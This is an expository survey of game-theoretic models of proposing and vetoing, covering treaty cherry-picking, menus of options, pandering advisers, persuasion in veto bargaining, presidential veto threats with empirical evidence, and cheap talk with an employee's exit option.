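As the number of treaties grows without limit, the president moderates almost every time, yet the approval rate falls to 25 per cent because the senate approves only treaties it can judge. With so many treaties to choose from, the moderate one has an x just below 2 and is worth almost nothing to the senate, whereas a cherry-picked one does real damage. Even a small risk of cherry-picking therefore makes the senate better off refusing a treaty it cannot judge.

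How much the senate's trust falls depends on how much the president can gain by cherry-picking. The exponential distribution has no upper limit, so with enough treaties to choose from, the president will find one worth many times more to him than any moderate treaty. If instead no treaty could be worth more than 3 to him, the senate would trust him more. Ali and colleagues' general formula gives the limiting rate of blind approval as the odds that the senate can judge, here 1/3, divided by the proportional gain from cherry-picking, here (3 − 2)/2. That makes the rate 2/3, and three quarters of proposals would pass. Good treaties would still be refused, but much less value would be lost than with the exponential distribution.

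### Teaching the senate to judge

In this model, the president gains, up to a point, by helping the senate to understand treaties, even though it could then catch him out more often. If λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2, both sides' payoffs double, and the approval rate doubles to about two thirds.

The president still proposes the same mix of good and bad treaties, because the senate must remain indifferent between approving and rejecting a treaty it can't judge. But when the senate is more likely to be able to judge a treaty, it can approve those it can't judge more often without tempting him to propose more bad ones. At λ = 1/2 it approves about half of the treaties it can't judge, and even a cherry-picked treaty is twice as likely to pass as before.

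This continues until λ reaches about two thirds, where the senate approves everything it can't judge. Beyond that point, better judgement still helps the senate but hurts the president, because it only stops treaties the senate would otherwise have approved by mistake. Ali and colleagues suggest that Wilson might have met less suspicion if he had involved the Senate in designing the treaty. They also use the result to explain why lobbyists put so much effort into educating regulators.

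The result also bears on Lodge's complaint. If nebulous wording makes a treaty harder to judge, it lowers λ. That would hurt a president whose senate already understands few treaties, but it could help one whose senate understands most treaties and trusts him on the others. The model doesn't quite cover this case, however, because λ is the same for every treaty. If a president wrote vaguely only when he had something to hide, the senate could infer from the vague wording that he was hiding something.

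If a division manager has to work to find projects, head office's ability to judge them also affects how hard she searches. Below the threshold, a head office that judges better approves more of what she proposes, so she searches harder. Head office may then do best to concentrate its attention on fewer divisions. If the manager's cost rises with the square of her effort, both her effort and head office's gain per successful search are proportional to λ, so head office's total gain is proportional to λ². A one-in-two chance of judging one division's projects is therefore worth twice as much as a one-in-four chance for each of two, as long as λ stays below the threshold.

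Ali and colleagues contrast this with a 1997 model by Aghion and Tirole, in which a better-informed boss discourages initiative by overruling staff. The two results concern different kinds of knowledge. A review team that helps head office understand the manager's project encourages her to look for more projects, while a central team that develops rival projects may make her stop looking.

### More options on the table, or a faster search

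Some institutions require the proposer to offer several options. Under the old "rule of three" in US federal hiring, the hiring manager received three candidates and chose among them. A responder who can't judge any of the options is in effect picking at random, but the menu can still help because the proposer can't fill it with only his favourite.

In the treaty example with λ = 0, the president would offer his two favourites. The average x on a menu of two is 1/2 lower than the x of his favourite alone, so the senate is willing to approve when there are up to six treaties, instead of up to three.

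When the senate can sometimes judge treaties, offering it a short menu may make approval less likely. With eight treaties and λ = 1/4, a menu of two reduces the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter. A president who can make only one proposal must choose between a treaty that an informed senate would approve and one that exploits an uninformed senate. With a menu of two, he can offer both. An informed senate picks the good treaty, but an uninformed senate refuses both because it might pick the bad one.

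For a large set of treaties, the menu must contain more than 1/e of them, or about 37 per cent, to restore trust. If the president fills the menu with his favourite fraction b of the set, their average x is 1 − ln b, which is below 2 only when b is above 1/e. Three names from a pool of a hundred would be far too few. Even so, for any set of two to ten treaties, the senate does better with a menu of two than with a single proposal, because it has a better choice when it can judge. The president gains from the menu of two only when the set has between four and seven treaties.

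Menus have other uses. Guo and Shmaya find that when the head office can judge every project, a second proposal provides a fallback better than outright refusal, and two proposals achieve as much as any larger number. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2019) shows that a menu can help a proposer who doesn't know what the veto holder wants.

A more productive proposer can make everyone worse off. Suppose the president searches over time, both sides discount later gains at a rate of 1, and an average of three new treaties arrive per unit of time. With λ = 1/4, he proposes the first treaty worth at least 0.907 to him. The average x above any cutoff is the cutoff plus 1, so the senate still gains a little on average from approving treaties it cannot judge, and it always approves them.

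If treaties turn up twice as fast and the senate keeps approving everything it can't judge, his cutoff will rise above 1, and the senate will lose on average from approving those treaties. In equilibrium the senate approves only about a third of the treaties it can't judge, which brings his cutoff back to 1. His payoff falls from 0.907 to 0.504 and the senate's from 0.097 to 0.063. A manager known to find projects quickly may therefore have more trouble getting them approved than a slower colleague.

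### Recommending what looks better

The president and the senate in the example rank treaties in opposite orders, but strategic selection can also distort advice when both sides agree on which option is best but disagree about doing nothing. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who values the chosen option as much as the decision-maker does, but gets nothing if the decision-maker refuses every option.

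Suppose a hiring committee recommends one of two candidates to a dean. In this example, which uses Che and colleagues' numbers, the risky candidate is worth either 1 or 7 to the university and the steady one either 4 or 6. All four combinations are equally likely. The committee knows the values and wants the better candidate. The dean can instead leave the post empty and spend the money elsewhere, which is worth 5.25 to her and nothing to the committee.

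Suppose the committee always recommended the better candidate. The risky one is better only when he is worth 7, so the dean would approve him if he were recommended. The steady one is better whenever the risky one is worth 1, and is then worth 5 on average, so the dean would reject him and keep the post empty. The steady candidate has the higher average, 5 against 4, but the dean would value the risky one more once the committee had recommended him.

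The committee knows this, so when the risky candidate is worth 1 and the steady one is worth 4, it sometimes recommends the risky one because the dean will accept him. Che and colleagues call this pandering. In equilibrium the committee does this in 40 per cent of such cases. Because it now recommends the steady candidate less often when he is worth only 4, his average value when recommended rises from 5 to 5.25. That makes the dean indifferent between hiring and refusing him, and she hires him a quarter of the time. The committee is then willing to mix its recommendations because a certain 1 is worth the same to it as a one-in-four chance of 4.

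| Dean's alternative worth 5.25 | Dean's payoff | Committee's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No hire | 5.25 | 0 |
| Equilibrium with pandering | 5.70 | 4.13 |
| Committee bound to recommend the better candidate | 6.13 | 3.50 |
| Dean bound to her equilibrium approval rates | 6.09 | 4.13 |
| Committee decides alone | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Unlike the president, who would gain by binding himself to moderate, the committee would lose by binding itself to honest rankings, because the dean would then never hire the steady candidate. The steady candidate also benefits from the committee's bias against him. Che and colleagues give the example of a candidate from a lesser-ranked school, whom a committee recommends only when he is clearly better than a rival from a stronger one. He gets fewer recommendations, but the dean takes them seriously.

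The dean can end up worse off when leaving the post empty becomes more attractive to her. If an empty post is worth 5 to her, the committee is honest, she can accept every recommendation, and her payoff is 6. As the value of an empty post rises to 5.5, the committee panders more and her payoff falls to 5.5. Above that value, no amount of pandering makes both candidates acceptable, and she ignores the committee. Whenever the empty post is worth between 5 and 6, she would gain by letting the committee decide alone. More generally, for two options with continuous values, Che and colleagues prove that full delegation is better than advice whenever advice involves pandering, under a condition on how the options compare. This strengthens Dessein's case for giving up control when the two sides disagree only about whether to act.

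Extra options also make the dean more willing to accept a proposal, whereas they make the senate less willing. If only one candidate were available, the dean would refuse him, since each is worth less than 5.25 to her on average. With both available, she hires one of them most of the time. The committee's recommendation is stronger evidence when it has chosen the candidate over a rival, and the dean needn't fear that it prefers someone who is bad for her. More options increase the responder's trust if both sides rank them alike, but reduce it if the proposer's favourites are the ones that harm the responder. Most real proposals probably fall between these cases.

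### Choosing what the veto holder learns

*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) lets the proposer control what the other side knows about the proposal, which wasn't possible in the models so far. In the leading example, an interest group drafts a bill and commissions research to persuade a legislator. Neither knows at first which policy would suit the legislator best. The group can design any study, but it must commit to the design and report the result truthfully.

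The status quo is at 0, the group's ideal policy is at 1, and the legislator's ideal policy is at an unknown point θ. If his loss is the squared distance between the policy and his ideal, he accepts a policy p above 0 only if p is at most twice the expected value of θ. The chamber applied the same test under the closed rule.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The legislator's ideal is then 0 on average, so without further information he refuses every change. If he privately learns θ exactly, the group's best proposal is 2/3, which passes whenever θ is at least 1/3. The best study reveals only whether θ is above or below −1/3. When θ is above that cutoff, it averages 1/3, so he is just willing to accept the same proposal, and it passes twice as often.

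| What the study reveals | Chance that policy changes | Group's loss | Legislator's gain over the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| θ exactly, to the legislator only | 1/3 | 0.704 | 0.148 |
| θ exactly, to both | 1/2 | 0.583 | 0.125 |
| Only whether θ is above −1/3 | 2/3 | 0.407 | 0 |

The cutoff is below zero because the group wants to include some legislators who would be better off refusing. If the cutoff is c, the group can propose 1 + c and the legislator accepts with probability (1 − c)/2. Lowering c makes the proposal smaller but more likely to pass. With squared losses, the best cutoff is −1/3. A group whose loss was the distance from 1 would set the cutoff at 0 and propose its ideal, which would pass half the time.

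As the last column shows, the legislator gains nothing on average when the group is precise about one fact and silent about everything else. He learns something true and relevant, but the group has chosen the study and the proposal so that he is just willing to accept. The president's best binding promise works the same way, mixing bad treaties in with the good ones until a senate that can't judge them is close to refusing.

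Kim and colleagues prove that if the legislator has squared losses and the proposer is risk-averse or risk-neutral, the proposer can always do as well as possible with either no information or a two-outcome test. Only one outcome of the test leads to a change of policy, so she does equally well whether she chooses her proposal before or after seeing the result.

Partial information helps the proposer when the legislator's ideal policy might lie well on the other side of the status quo from hers. If his ideal is never below 0, he will accept some change whatever he learns, and a study only makes the size of that change uncertain. If his ideal is at least 1/2 on average, he already accepts the proposer's favourite policy. Suppose instead that his average ideal, m, is between 0 and 1/2 and that his ideal could lie as far as d below 0. When the proposer's losses are also squared, a study helps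 her if d(1 − 2m) is greater than m². At m = 0.1 this requires a d of only about 0.013, but at m = 0.4 it requires 0.8. A proposer who can already get most of what she wants should not risk a study that might show the legislator he wants the opposite.

Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2024) stress in the journal version of *Persuasion in veto bargaining* that persuasion matters most when the two sides are far apart, because the right to propose is then worth little by itself.

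The result that the best choice is either silence or a single test depends on squared losses. If the legislator's loss is simply the distance from his ideal, a study can be worthwhile even when he certainly wants some change, and the best study may need more than two possible outcomes. The proposer may also do better by waiting for the result before making her proposal.

The group's commitment to the study matters more. If the group already knew θ, the legislator would learn nothing from cheap talk, because the group wants a policy of 1 whatever θ is. Truthful disclosure would not generally be enough either. A group that knew θ was high would say so that it could propose more than 2/3, and the legislator would then take silence as a sign that θ was lower. An interest group that wants the benefit of a two-outcome test needs to give the study to someone who will publish only the test's result.

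## A president who threatens to veto a bill

A US president usually knows which bills he would sign, and Congress has to guess. Here the side with the veto is the informed one, unlike the legislator who relied on an interest group's study and did not know which policy would suit him. The president can therefore try to influence a bill by threatening a veto before Congress passes it. President Reagan told supporters of a tax increase to "go ahead and make my day". President Clinton warned Congress about a foreign-aid bill in 1995: "If this bill passes in its present form I will veto it."

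Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, use these two threats to illustrate different theories. Reagan took a position that he could not abandon without embarrassment, while Clinton hinted to Congress what he would accept. Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, provides the theory for Clinton's kind of threat. In the model, the president speaks, Congress proposes a bill, and the president signs or vetoes it. His words are cheap talk, and Congress cares about his ideal policy, θ, only because it determines what he will sign.

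### Two messages and no more

In this example, the status quo is 0, Congress's ideal is 1, and the president's ideal, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Both sides have squared losses. Without talk, Congress chooses a single bill, p. The president signs it if p is at least as close to θ as 0 is, so he signs whenever θ is at least p/2, which has a probability of 1 − p/2. A bill that passes reduces Congress's loss from 1 to (1 − p)², a gain of p(2 − p). Congress's expected gain is p(2 − p)²/2, which is largest at p = 2/3. The president vetoes that bill a third of the time, and Congress gains 0.593 on average.

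The president can't simply announce his ideal. If Congress believed that θ was 0.4, it would propose 0.8, which would leave him no better off than under the status quo. He would do better to claim that θ was 0.2, because Congress would then propose 0.4, his ideal.

Suppose instead that the president can either threaten or acquiesce. Congress answers a threat with a compromise, p, and acquiescence with its own ideal, 1. A president whose ideal is halfway between these bills, at t = (1 + p)/2, is indifferent between the two messages. Presidents with ideals below t threaten. After a threat, Congress takes t as given and chooses p to maximise p(2 − p)(t − p/2), its gain from the bill multiplied by the share of presidents who threaten and then sign. The best p satisfies 2(1 − p)(t − p/2) = p(2 − p)/2. Since t − p/2 = 1/2, this reduces to p² − 4p + 2 = 0, so p = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and t is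 about 0.793.

| President's ideal | Share of presidents | Message | Bill | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.293 | 29% | threat | 0.586 | vetoes it |
| 0.293 to 0.5 | 21% | threat | 0.586 | signs it, but would have vetoed 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.793 | 29% | threat | 0.586 | signs it, and would have signed 1 |
| Above 0.793 | 21% | acquiescence | 1 | signs it |

Congress gains 0.828 when the compromise passes, which happens half the time, and 1 when the president acquiesces. Its average gain rises to 0.621, and vetoes fall from 33 to 29 per cent.

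Presidents in the third row are bluffing. They get away with it because those in the second row send the same message and mean it. Congress knows that more than a third of threats are bluffs, but it can't tell which ones.

More exact threats would not work. Suppose Congress answered a strong threat with a bill at 0.4 and a mild one with a bill at 0.6. Only presidents with ideals above 0.5 would choose the mild threat, and all of them would sign a bill at 1, so Congress would propose 1 instead of 0.6. The same argument applies to any two bills a and b, with a below b. A president who chooses the message that leads to b has an ideal above (a + b)/2, so he would sign anything up to a + b. Congress can therefore raise b without risking a veto, unless b is already at 1. Talk can lead to at most two bills, one compromise and Congress's favourite.

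This limit holds however close the two sides' preferences are, whereas in the Crawford–Sobel model a smaller bias allows more messages. It also explains why the president vetoes a bill only after Congress has compromised, a result Matthews calls ironic. A president who acquiesces always prefers Congress's ideal bill to the status quo and so signs it, but some presidents who threaten a veto will refuse any change that Congress would offer.

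Talk leaves some presidents worse off. In the example, those with ideals between 0.626 and 0.833 would rather have the bill of 2/3 that Congress proposes when nobody talks. Cameron and McCarty point out that Congress can't lose from an informative speech, since it could ignore the speech. Like other models of cheap talk, this one also has an equilibrium in which Congress ignores what the president says.

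Threats also fail if Congress is unwilling to compromise a little. With squared losses, Congress loses almost nothing by proposing a bill slightly below 1, and it avoids some vetoes. If its loss were simply the distance from 1, its best answer to a threat would be to propose t. But t has to be halfway between the compromise and 1, so t and the compromise would both have to equal 1, and the threat would achieve nothing.

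### Letting the president choose from a range

In Matthews's equilibrium, the president in effect chooses between 0.586 and 1. Kartik and colleagues ask which menu of options Congress would offer if it could commit to one. With two bills, Congress would set the compromise at 0.5 and gain 0.625. It can't do this through talk, because after hearing a threat it would want to propose about 0.57.

Congress does better still by letting the president pick any policy from 0 to 1. He then picks θ and never uses his veto. Congress's average loss is 1/3, so its gain over the status quo is 0.667. If Congress required the policy to be at least c, its gain would fall by c³/6.

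| Arrangement | Chance of a veto | Congress's gain | President's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress knows θ | 0 | 0.833 | 0.083 |
| One bill, no talk | 0.333 | 0.593 | 0.037 |
| Talk, then one bill | 0.293 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| Binding choice of 0.5 or 1 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.021 |
| Any policy from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

Congress does best by giving the president his ideal policy every time, even though it has the sole right to propose. If it left a gap in the range, policy would vary more around the same average, just as capacity does when head office bans some middling levels, and a risk-averse Congress dislikes that variation. If lower ideals were more common than higher ones, the average would fall too.

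Kartik and colleagues prove that the full range is the best menu if the density of θ decreases as θ goes from 0 to 1, or if Congress is risk-averse enough. With squared losses, the density can rise, provided its proportional rate of increase at each θ is no more than 2/(1 − θ). The result also requires that the president might want no change. If Congress knew that θ was at least 0.2, every president would accept 0.4, so Congress could leave anything lower off the menu.

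At the other extreme, Congress offers only its own ideal. This is best if, for example, its loss is the distance from 1 and higher values of θ are more likely. It is never best with squared losses, for the same reason that Congress is willing to compromise after a threat. Between these extremes, the best menu is often a range from some minimum up to 1. This is true when θ has a log-concave density, such as a uniform or normal one, and Congress's loss is linear, squared or a mixture of the two.

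Kartik and colleagues also find that, under the conditions above, Congress can't do better by offering lotteries over policies. A judicial nominee with a short record, for example, is something of a lottery for the senators who vote on his confirmation.

A range with a minimum can also be better for both sides than talk. If Congress lowers its compromise after a veto threat, it wins over a few presidents who would have vetoed, but every other president who made the threat gets the lower policy too. If Congress instead lowers the minimum of a range, presidents who want more still choose more. Congress is therefore willing to set the minimum below the compromise, and under Kartik and colleagues' conditions, no president is worse off with the range than with talk.

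The president gets less freedom when the two sides are more likely to agree. Suppose the density of θ rises in proportion to θ, so that an ideal of 0.8 is twice as likely as one of 0.4. The best range now runs from 0.5 to 1, and Congress accepts a 6 per cent chance of a veto, though this raises its average gain only from 0.833 to 0.839. The usual finding, that closer allies get more discretion, comes from models in which the expert's knowledge is useful to whoever delegates. Here Congress has no use for what the president knows and offers him freedom only to avoid a veto, so it has less reason to offer it when a veto is less likely. In the same way, a salesperson who earns more on better products should show fewer products to customers who seem wealthy.

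Congress can write such a range into a law by authorising spending up to a limit, or by leaving terms loose and letting the executive fill them in. In 2007 it passed an Iraq war funding bill that set an April 2008 deadline for withdrawing American troops. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and the Democrats lacked the votes to override him. The act that followed replaced the deadline with vague metrics. Kartik and colleagues read this as a case of Congress giving a hostile president more discretion than it thought ideal. They admit that this explanation is hard to test systematically, because a legislature may also grant discretion to make use of the executive's expertise. A president may also use his freedom earlier, by influencing which version of a bill Congress passes.

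The menu also has to be final. This does not hurt Congress if the menu covers the full range, since no president then has a reason to refuse it and wait. With a narrower menu, Congress may want to make a better offer after a veto, and a president who expects this may veto a bill he prefers to the status quo. Such a veto is a bluff, and a riskier one than a threat because bargaining may break down. Cameron and McCarty give an example in which the president is either a moderate with an ideal of 0.6 or an extremist with an ideal of 0.25. Congress first passes a bill at 1 and, after a veto, one at 0.5. If a moderate signs the first bill, the outcome is 0.4 from his ideal. If he vetoes it to look extreme, he can get a bill 0.1 from his ideal, but if bargaining breaks down the status quo remains, 0.6 away. He signs the first bill only if the chance of a breakdown is at least 60 per cent.

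### Threats that bind the speaker

The rival theory, which Ingberman and Yao published in 1991, assumes that Congress already knows the president's preferences and so learns nothing about them from a threat. The threat works because the president would be penalized for breaking his word, presumably by voters.

Suppose a president's ideal is known to be 0.4. Without a threat, Congress passes 0.8, as Romer and Rosenthal's proposer would. If he vows to veto anything above 0.7, and signing such a bill would add 0.07 to his loss, then a bill at 0.75 would leave him with a loss of 0.1225 plus the 0.07 penalty. That is more than the 0.16 he loses under the status quo, so he would veto it, and Congress passes 0.7 instead.

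A tougher vow wouldn't get him a better bill. If he vowed to veto anything above 0.6, Congress could still pass 0.7. Signing it would give him a loss of 0.09 plus the penalty of 0.07 for breaking his vow. The total, 0.16, is no worse than the status quo, so he would sign. With a penalty of 0.16, he could hold out for exactly 0.4.

A good threat is therefore exact in this theory, because a president who would be penalized for backing down wants to draw the line where it helps him most. In Matthews's theory a good threat is vague, because a president who faces no penalty for bluffing can't make a precise demand credible.

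The theories also differ on what happens after a threat. Under the commitment account, the president never signs a bill that meets only some of his demands. He vetoes a bill only when he knows Congress will override him, so he keeps his word and the bill still becomes law. In Matthews's account, a president who has made a threat often signs a bill that meets only some of his demands, and sometimes vetoes one without being overridden.

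### What presidents' threats have achieved

Presidents threaten far more often than they veto. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2 per cent of enactments, but the rate reached 20 per cent for very important bills when different parties held Congress and the presidency. He describes a "drum-beat" of threats in those cases.

To compare the two theories, Cameron and colleagues examined 443 bills from the same period, leaving out minor ones. Coders recorded whether the president had threatened to veto each bill, whether Congress had then changed it to meet his objections, and what he did with it. He had threatened to veto 106 of the bills.

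| Congress's response to the threat | Vetoed | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| No concession | 33 | 0 |
| Some concessions | 36 | 27 |
| All demands met | 0 | 10 |

The counts understate how effective threats were, because the sample includes every veto of a non-minor bill but only some of the bills presidents signed. Weighting the counts to correct for this gives an estimate that Congress made some concession on about nine in ten threatened bills.

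They also count heavily against the commitment account. Presidents signed an estimated 53 per cent of threatened bills after getting only part of what they had demanded. Coding mistakes could explain this only if the error rate were nearly 60 per cent. The commitment account also rules out another 29 cases, in which the president vetoed a bill after a partial concession and Congress did not override him.

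Neither theory allows for the 33 threats that brought no concession. In 18 of these cases, Congress overrode the veto or came within ten votes of overriding it, so any concessions may have been too small to notice. Another five cases involved election-year bills on which the override failed by a wide margin, and Congress may have wanted a veto to embarrass the president. The other ten have no obvious explanation.

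Vetoes that came without warning are a further difficulty for Matthews's theory. In his informative equilibrium, a president threatens before vetoing a bill, but 93 of the 162 vetoes in the sample followed no threat. Cameron and colleagues count these as consistent with the theory because it also has an equilibrium in which talk is useless. A theory with both equilibria could fit almost any record, so they had to assume that the informative one occurs whenever it can, and that presidents otherwise don't threaten. The theory fits important legislation better. Presidents gave warning before 18 of their 26 vetoes of landmark bills, but before only 36 of 110 vetoes of ordinary ones.

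The sample also leaves out bills that never passed, and a threat may have its greatest effect by stopping a bill from passing. Rice and Kernell (2019), in *Presidents' Vetoes and Audience Costs*, traced 20 bills that pollsters asked about after a threat. Presidents vetoed ten, seven died in Congress and three became law.

The commitment account needs a president to be penalised for backing down from a threat, but the same polls make it hard to see why the public as a whole would punish him. Across 36 questions asked since 1947, an average of 39 per cent of respondents wanted the president to carry out his threat and 48 per cent did not. His own party might punish him, since an average of 54 per cent of its supporters favoured the veto, compared with 29 per cent of the other party's. Cameron and colleagues accept that some threats do commit the president, such as the first President Bush's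 promise to veto new taxes, but they conclude that such threats are rare and that a better theory would have to explain where the penalty comes from.

Since 1985, the White House budget office has put many veto threats in documents called Statements of Administration Policy. Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric* describes these threats as formal, public counter-offers. They can name the provisions the president objects to, so Congress learns more from them than from the single threat in Matthews's model, where policy varies along only one dimension.

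*Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (Hassell and Kernell, 2016) examines how veto threats affect riders, the extra provisions that Congress attaches to annual spending bills because the president can hardly risk vetoing those bills. Hassell and Kernell (2016) summarise the research in *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills*, which covers 989 riders from 1985 to 2008. They estimate that Congress had an 18 per cent chance of removing a rider without a threat, and that a threat raised this to 58 per cent.

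Presidents choose which riders to threaten, and may pick those that their allies are already fighting. Hassell and Kernell compare threatened riders with similar unthreatened ones, which reduces this selection bias but can't eliminate it. Some threats also came when the president had little reason to fear Congress. They count 66 threatened riders between 2003 and 2006, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers.

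Veto threats had little or no effect in the House. In the Senate, they made filibusters more likely and led leaders to leave disputes for the final negotiations between the two chambers. Hassell and Kernell argue that a threat shows the president's allies which provisions to resist. In Matthews's explanation, by contrast, Congress is a single player that learns what the president will sign. If Hassell and Kernell are right, a threat can work even when the bill's sponsors learn nothing new about the president's preferences, because senators in his party can block a rider that he might have signed.

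## An employee who can speak up or leave

A president who vetoes a bill keeps the old policy and goes on dealing with Congress. An employee who can't accept her employer's decision may have to resign. Resigning is also a veto, but it ends the relationship instead of keeping the old policy, and it often harms both sides. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* described leaving and speaking up as two ways of dealing with trouble in a firm, a party or a public service. At first he seemed to treat them mainly as substitutes, but in 1987 he wrote that the threat of exit "may powerfully reinforce" the voice of important customers or members.

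Shimizu (2016), in *Cheap Talk with an Exit Option*, explains how this could happen by adding one step to the Crawford–Sobel model. Suppose an employee runs a company's workshop and knows how much equipment it needs, θ. She talks to her employer, who decides how much to buy, and then she stays or resigns. If she stays, he wants the amount to equal θ and she wants θ + b, with squared losses as before. If she resigns, each gets a fixed payoff.

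Let d be the largest gap the employee will tolerate between the decision and the one she wants. A small d means her best alternative is almost as good as her present job could ever be, so her threat to leave is credible.

### Why the threat makes her honest

Suppose first that d = 0. The employee stays only if she gets exactly θ + b, and an employer who badly needs her will give her that whenever he knows θ. It is therefore in her interest to tell him θ. In plain cheap talk he would correct for her bias, but here she would leave if he did.

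With b = 0.05 and d = 0.05, she can report which tenth of the scale contains the state. If she says "between 0.40 and 0.50", she wants a decision between 0.45 and 0.55, and only 0.50 is within 0.05 of every point in that range. The employer would rather choose 0.45, but she would leave whenever the state is above 0.45, so he chooses 0.50. If she says "between 0.50 and 0.60", he chooses 0.60. When the state is exactly 0.50, she wants 0.55, which is halfway between the two decisions, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The ranges can all have the same length because each decision already includes her bias.

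She never resigns in this equilibrium, and the employer's loss is b² + d²/3, or 0.0033. With three plain words it would be 0.0159.

A weaker threat can still help. If d = 0.20, Shimizu's formulas give four messages in the most informative equilibrium without a resignation, with cutoffs at 0.02, 0.24 and 0.60. The employer answers the two lower messages with the midpoints of their ranges, 0.01 and 0.13, as he would in plain cheap talk. He answers the two higher ones with 0.45 and 0.85, both above the midpoints. Plain cheap talk is least precise about high states, so the employer's decision is most likely to be far from what the employee wants when the state is high, and that is where he first has to move toward her preference.

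| Employee's tolerance d, with b = 0.05 | Messages | Employer's loss | Employee's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.317 (the threat has no effect) | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.0114 | 0.0109 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 |

As d approaches zero, the number of messages grows without limit and the decision approaches θ + b in every state. Full delegation would produce the same outcome, but here the employer still makes the decision. In Matthews's model, by contrast, veto threats can lead to at most two bills. Shimizu attributes the difference to what the adviser knows, since a president reveals only his own preferences while the employee reveals a fact that matters to both sides. It seems at least as important that Shimizu's general result assumes both ends of the range of acceptable decisions rise with the state, while one end of a president's range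 is always the status quo.

### When both sides gain

In the equal-range equilibrium, the employer gives way only if he would rather accept a decision b + d away from the one he wants than have the employee resign. If b and d are both 0.05, that distance is 0.10.

The bias also has to be moderate. If it is below about 0.289 and the threat to leave is credible enough, both sides do better than in any equilibrium without an exit option. At b = 0.27, for example, talk without an exit option conveys nothing and the employer loses 0.0833, but with d = 0.05 he loses only 0.0737. Under the same threat at b = 0.5, the employee still reveals a great deal, as much as at b = 0.27, but his loss rises to 0.2508 because he has to do what she wants with the information.

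In Shimizu's numerical example, b and d are both 1/4, and the employer gets 1 if the employee stays and he makes his ideal decision. If a resignation leaves him with 3/4 or less, she can report which half of the scale contains the state, and he responds by choosing 1/2 or 1. His average payoff is 11/12. He would get the same if she couldn't leave, because he would then ignore her and choose 1/2. The employee gets the whole benefit of the information, with her average loss falling from 0.146 to 0.021.

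Now suppose the employer finds it easier to replace her, so that a resignation leaves him with a payoff slightly above 3/4. He would choose 1/4 if he heard that the state was in the lower half, accepting that she might leave, and 3/4 if he heard that it was in the upper half. But an employee whose state is just below 1/2 wants almost exactly 3/4, so she would claim to be in the upper half, and the code no longer works. He gets no useful advice and chooses 1/2, she resigns in half of all states, and his payoff drops to about 0.83. A resignation would have to leave him with about 0.89 for him to be as well off as when she was harder to replace.

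Shimizu suggests that an employer can make an employee's threat to leave credible through her pay. If he sets her share of the job's value just above what she could get elsewhere, she will leave over small disagreements, so he has to listen and she can be frank. This works if the job's value exceeds the combined value of both sides' alternatives by more than b². It gets him close to full delegation without having to promise not to overrule her, a promise Dessein's head office would be tempted to break. But the employee keeps little of the benefit, because her pay leaves her barely better off than if she resigned.

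The employer also needs to know her alternatives precisely. If he believes d is 0.05 when it is 0.04, and both keep to the code with ten messages, she resigns whenever the state is within 0.01 of either end of a range, which happens a fifth of the time. An arrangement that relies on keeping an employee close to leaving is therefore riskier than the losses in the table suggest.

### A choice between whole numbers

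An earlier paper with the same main title, *Cheap talk with an exit option* (Shimizu 2013), considers an employer who can choose from only a few separate actions. Talk can then be informative if and only if the bias is small enough or large enough. In most models of cheap talk, a larger bias only makes communication worse.

For example, suppose the workshop needs either no new assistant or one, and the employer can hire none, one or two. The employee wants b more assistants than the workshop needs. She resigns if the number hired differs from what she wants by more than 0.7, which would be a disaster for the employer.

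If b is below 0.5, she would rather have the number of assistants the workshop needs than one more, so she tells the truth. At b = 0.6, she would rather have one too many, but she would stay if her employer hired only what the workshop needs. If he believed her, he would hire exactly the number she said it needed, so she would ask for an assistant even when it needed none. Her advice is therefore useless, and he hires one whatever she says. At b = 0.8, she would resign if he hired only what the workshop needs, so to keep her he has to hire one when it needs none and two when it needs one. These are the numbers she likes best, so she tells the truth again.

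The middle case is the worst for communication because her bias is large enough to make her exaggerate but too small to make her leave. In this example, she is honest again for any bias between 0.7 and 1.5.

### When refusal is a disaster

With d = 0.05, no single decision could keep the employee in every state, so an employer who wants to be sure of keeping her needs at least ten messages. Empty talk is always possible in the plain model, but here it would sometimes lead her to resign.

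In *Strategic information transmission with sender's approval*, Forges and Renault (2020) study this problem in a more general setting. The adviser is one of a finite number of types, which differ in what they want and in what they would get by refusing. She talks, the other side makes a proposal, and she accepts or refuses it. A refusal is so bad for the proposer that avoiding it comes first. Forges and Renault ask whether there is an equilibrium in which the adviser never refuses.

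One of their examples is a government negotiating with a kidnapper. The government has 100 units of concessions, which it can use to release political prisoners or pay money, and it wants to give up as little as possible. A political kidnapper values prisoners, dislikes money and demands at least 30 more units of prisoners than of money. A mercenary wants money, dislikes prisoners and demands at least 40 more units of money than of prisoners. An opportunist likes both, counts money double and demands a total value of at least 20.

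No offer satisfies both the political kidnapper and the mercenary, so a government that learns nothing risks the hostage's life whatever it offers. It can't rely on the kidnapper to reveal his exact type either. If it knew the type, it would offer 30 units of prisoners to the political kidnapper, 40 units of money to the mercenary and 10 units of money to the opportunist, so the opportunist would pretend to be a mercenary. The government can solve this by asking only whether the kidnapper is political. If he says yes, he gets 30 units of prisoners, and otherwise he gets 40 units of money. The opportunist gets four times as much money as he would have settled for, but all three types answer truthfully and accept the offer.

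### Four conditions that prevent a refusal

Forges and Renault show that an equilibrium without refusal exists if any one of four conditions holds. In each case the adviser doesn't need to randomise.

Having only two types is enough. If some proposal suits both, the proposer can make it without learning anything. If none does, each type would refuse the proposal meant for the other, so neither gains by lying. The same argument works for any number of types if they fall into separate groups, where some proposal suits everyone in each group but no proposal suits members of different groups.

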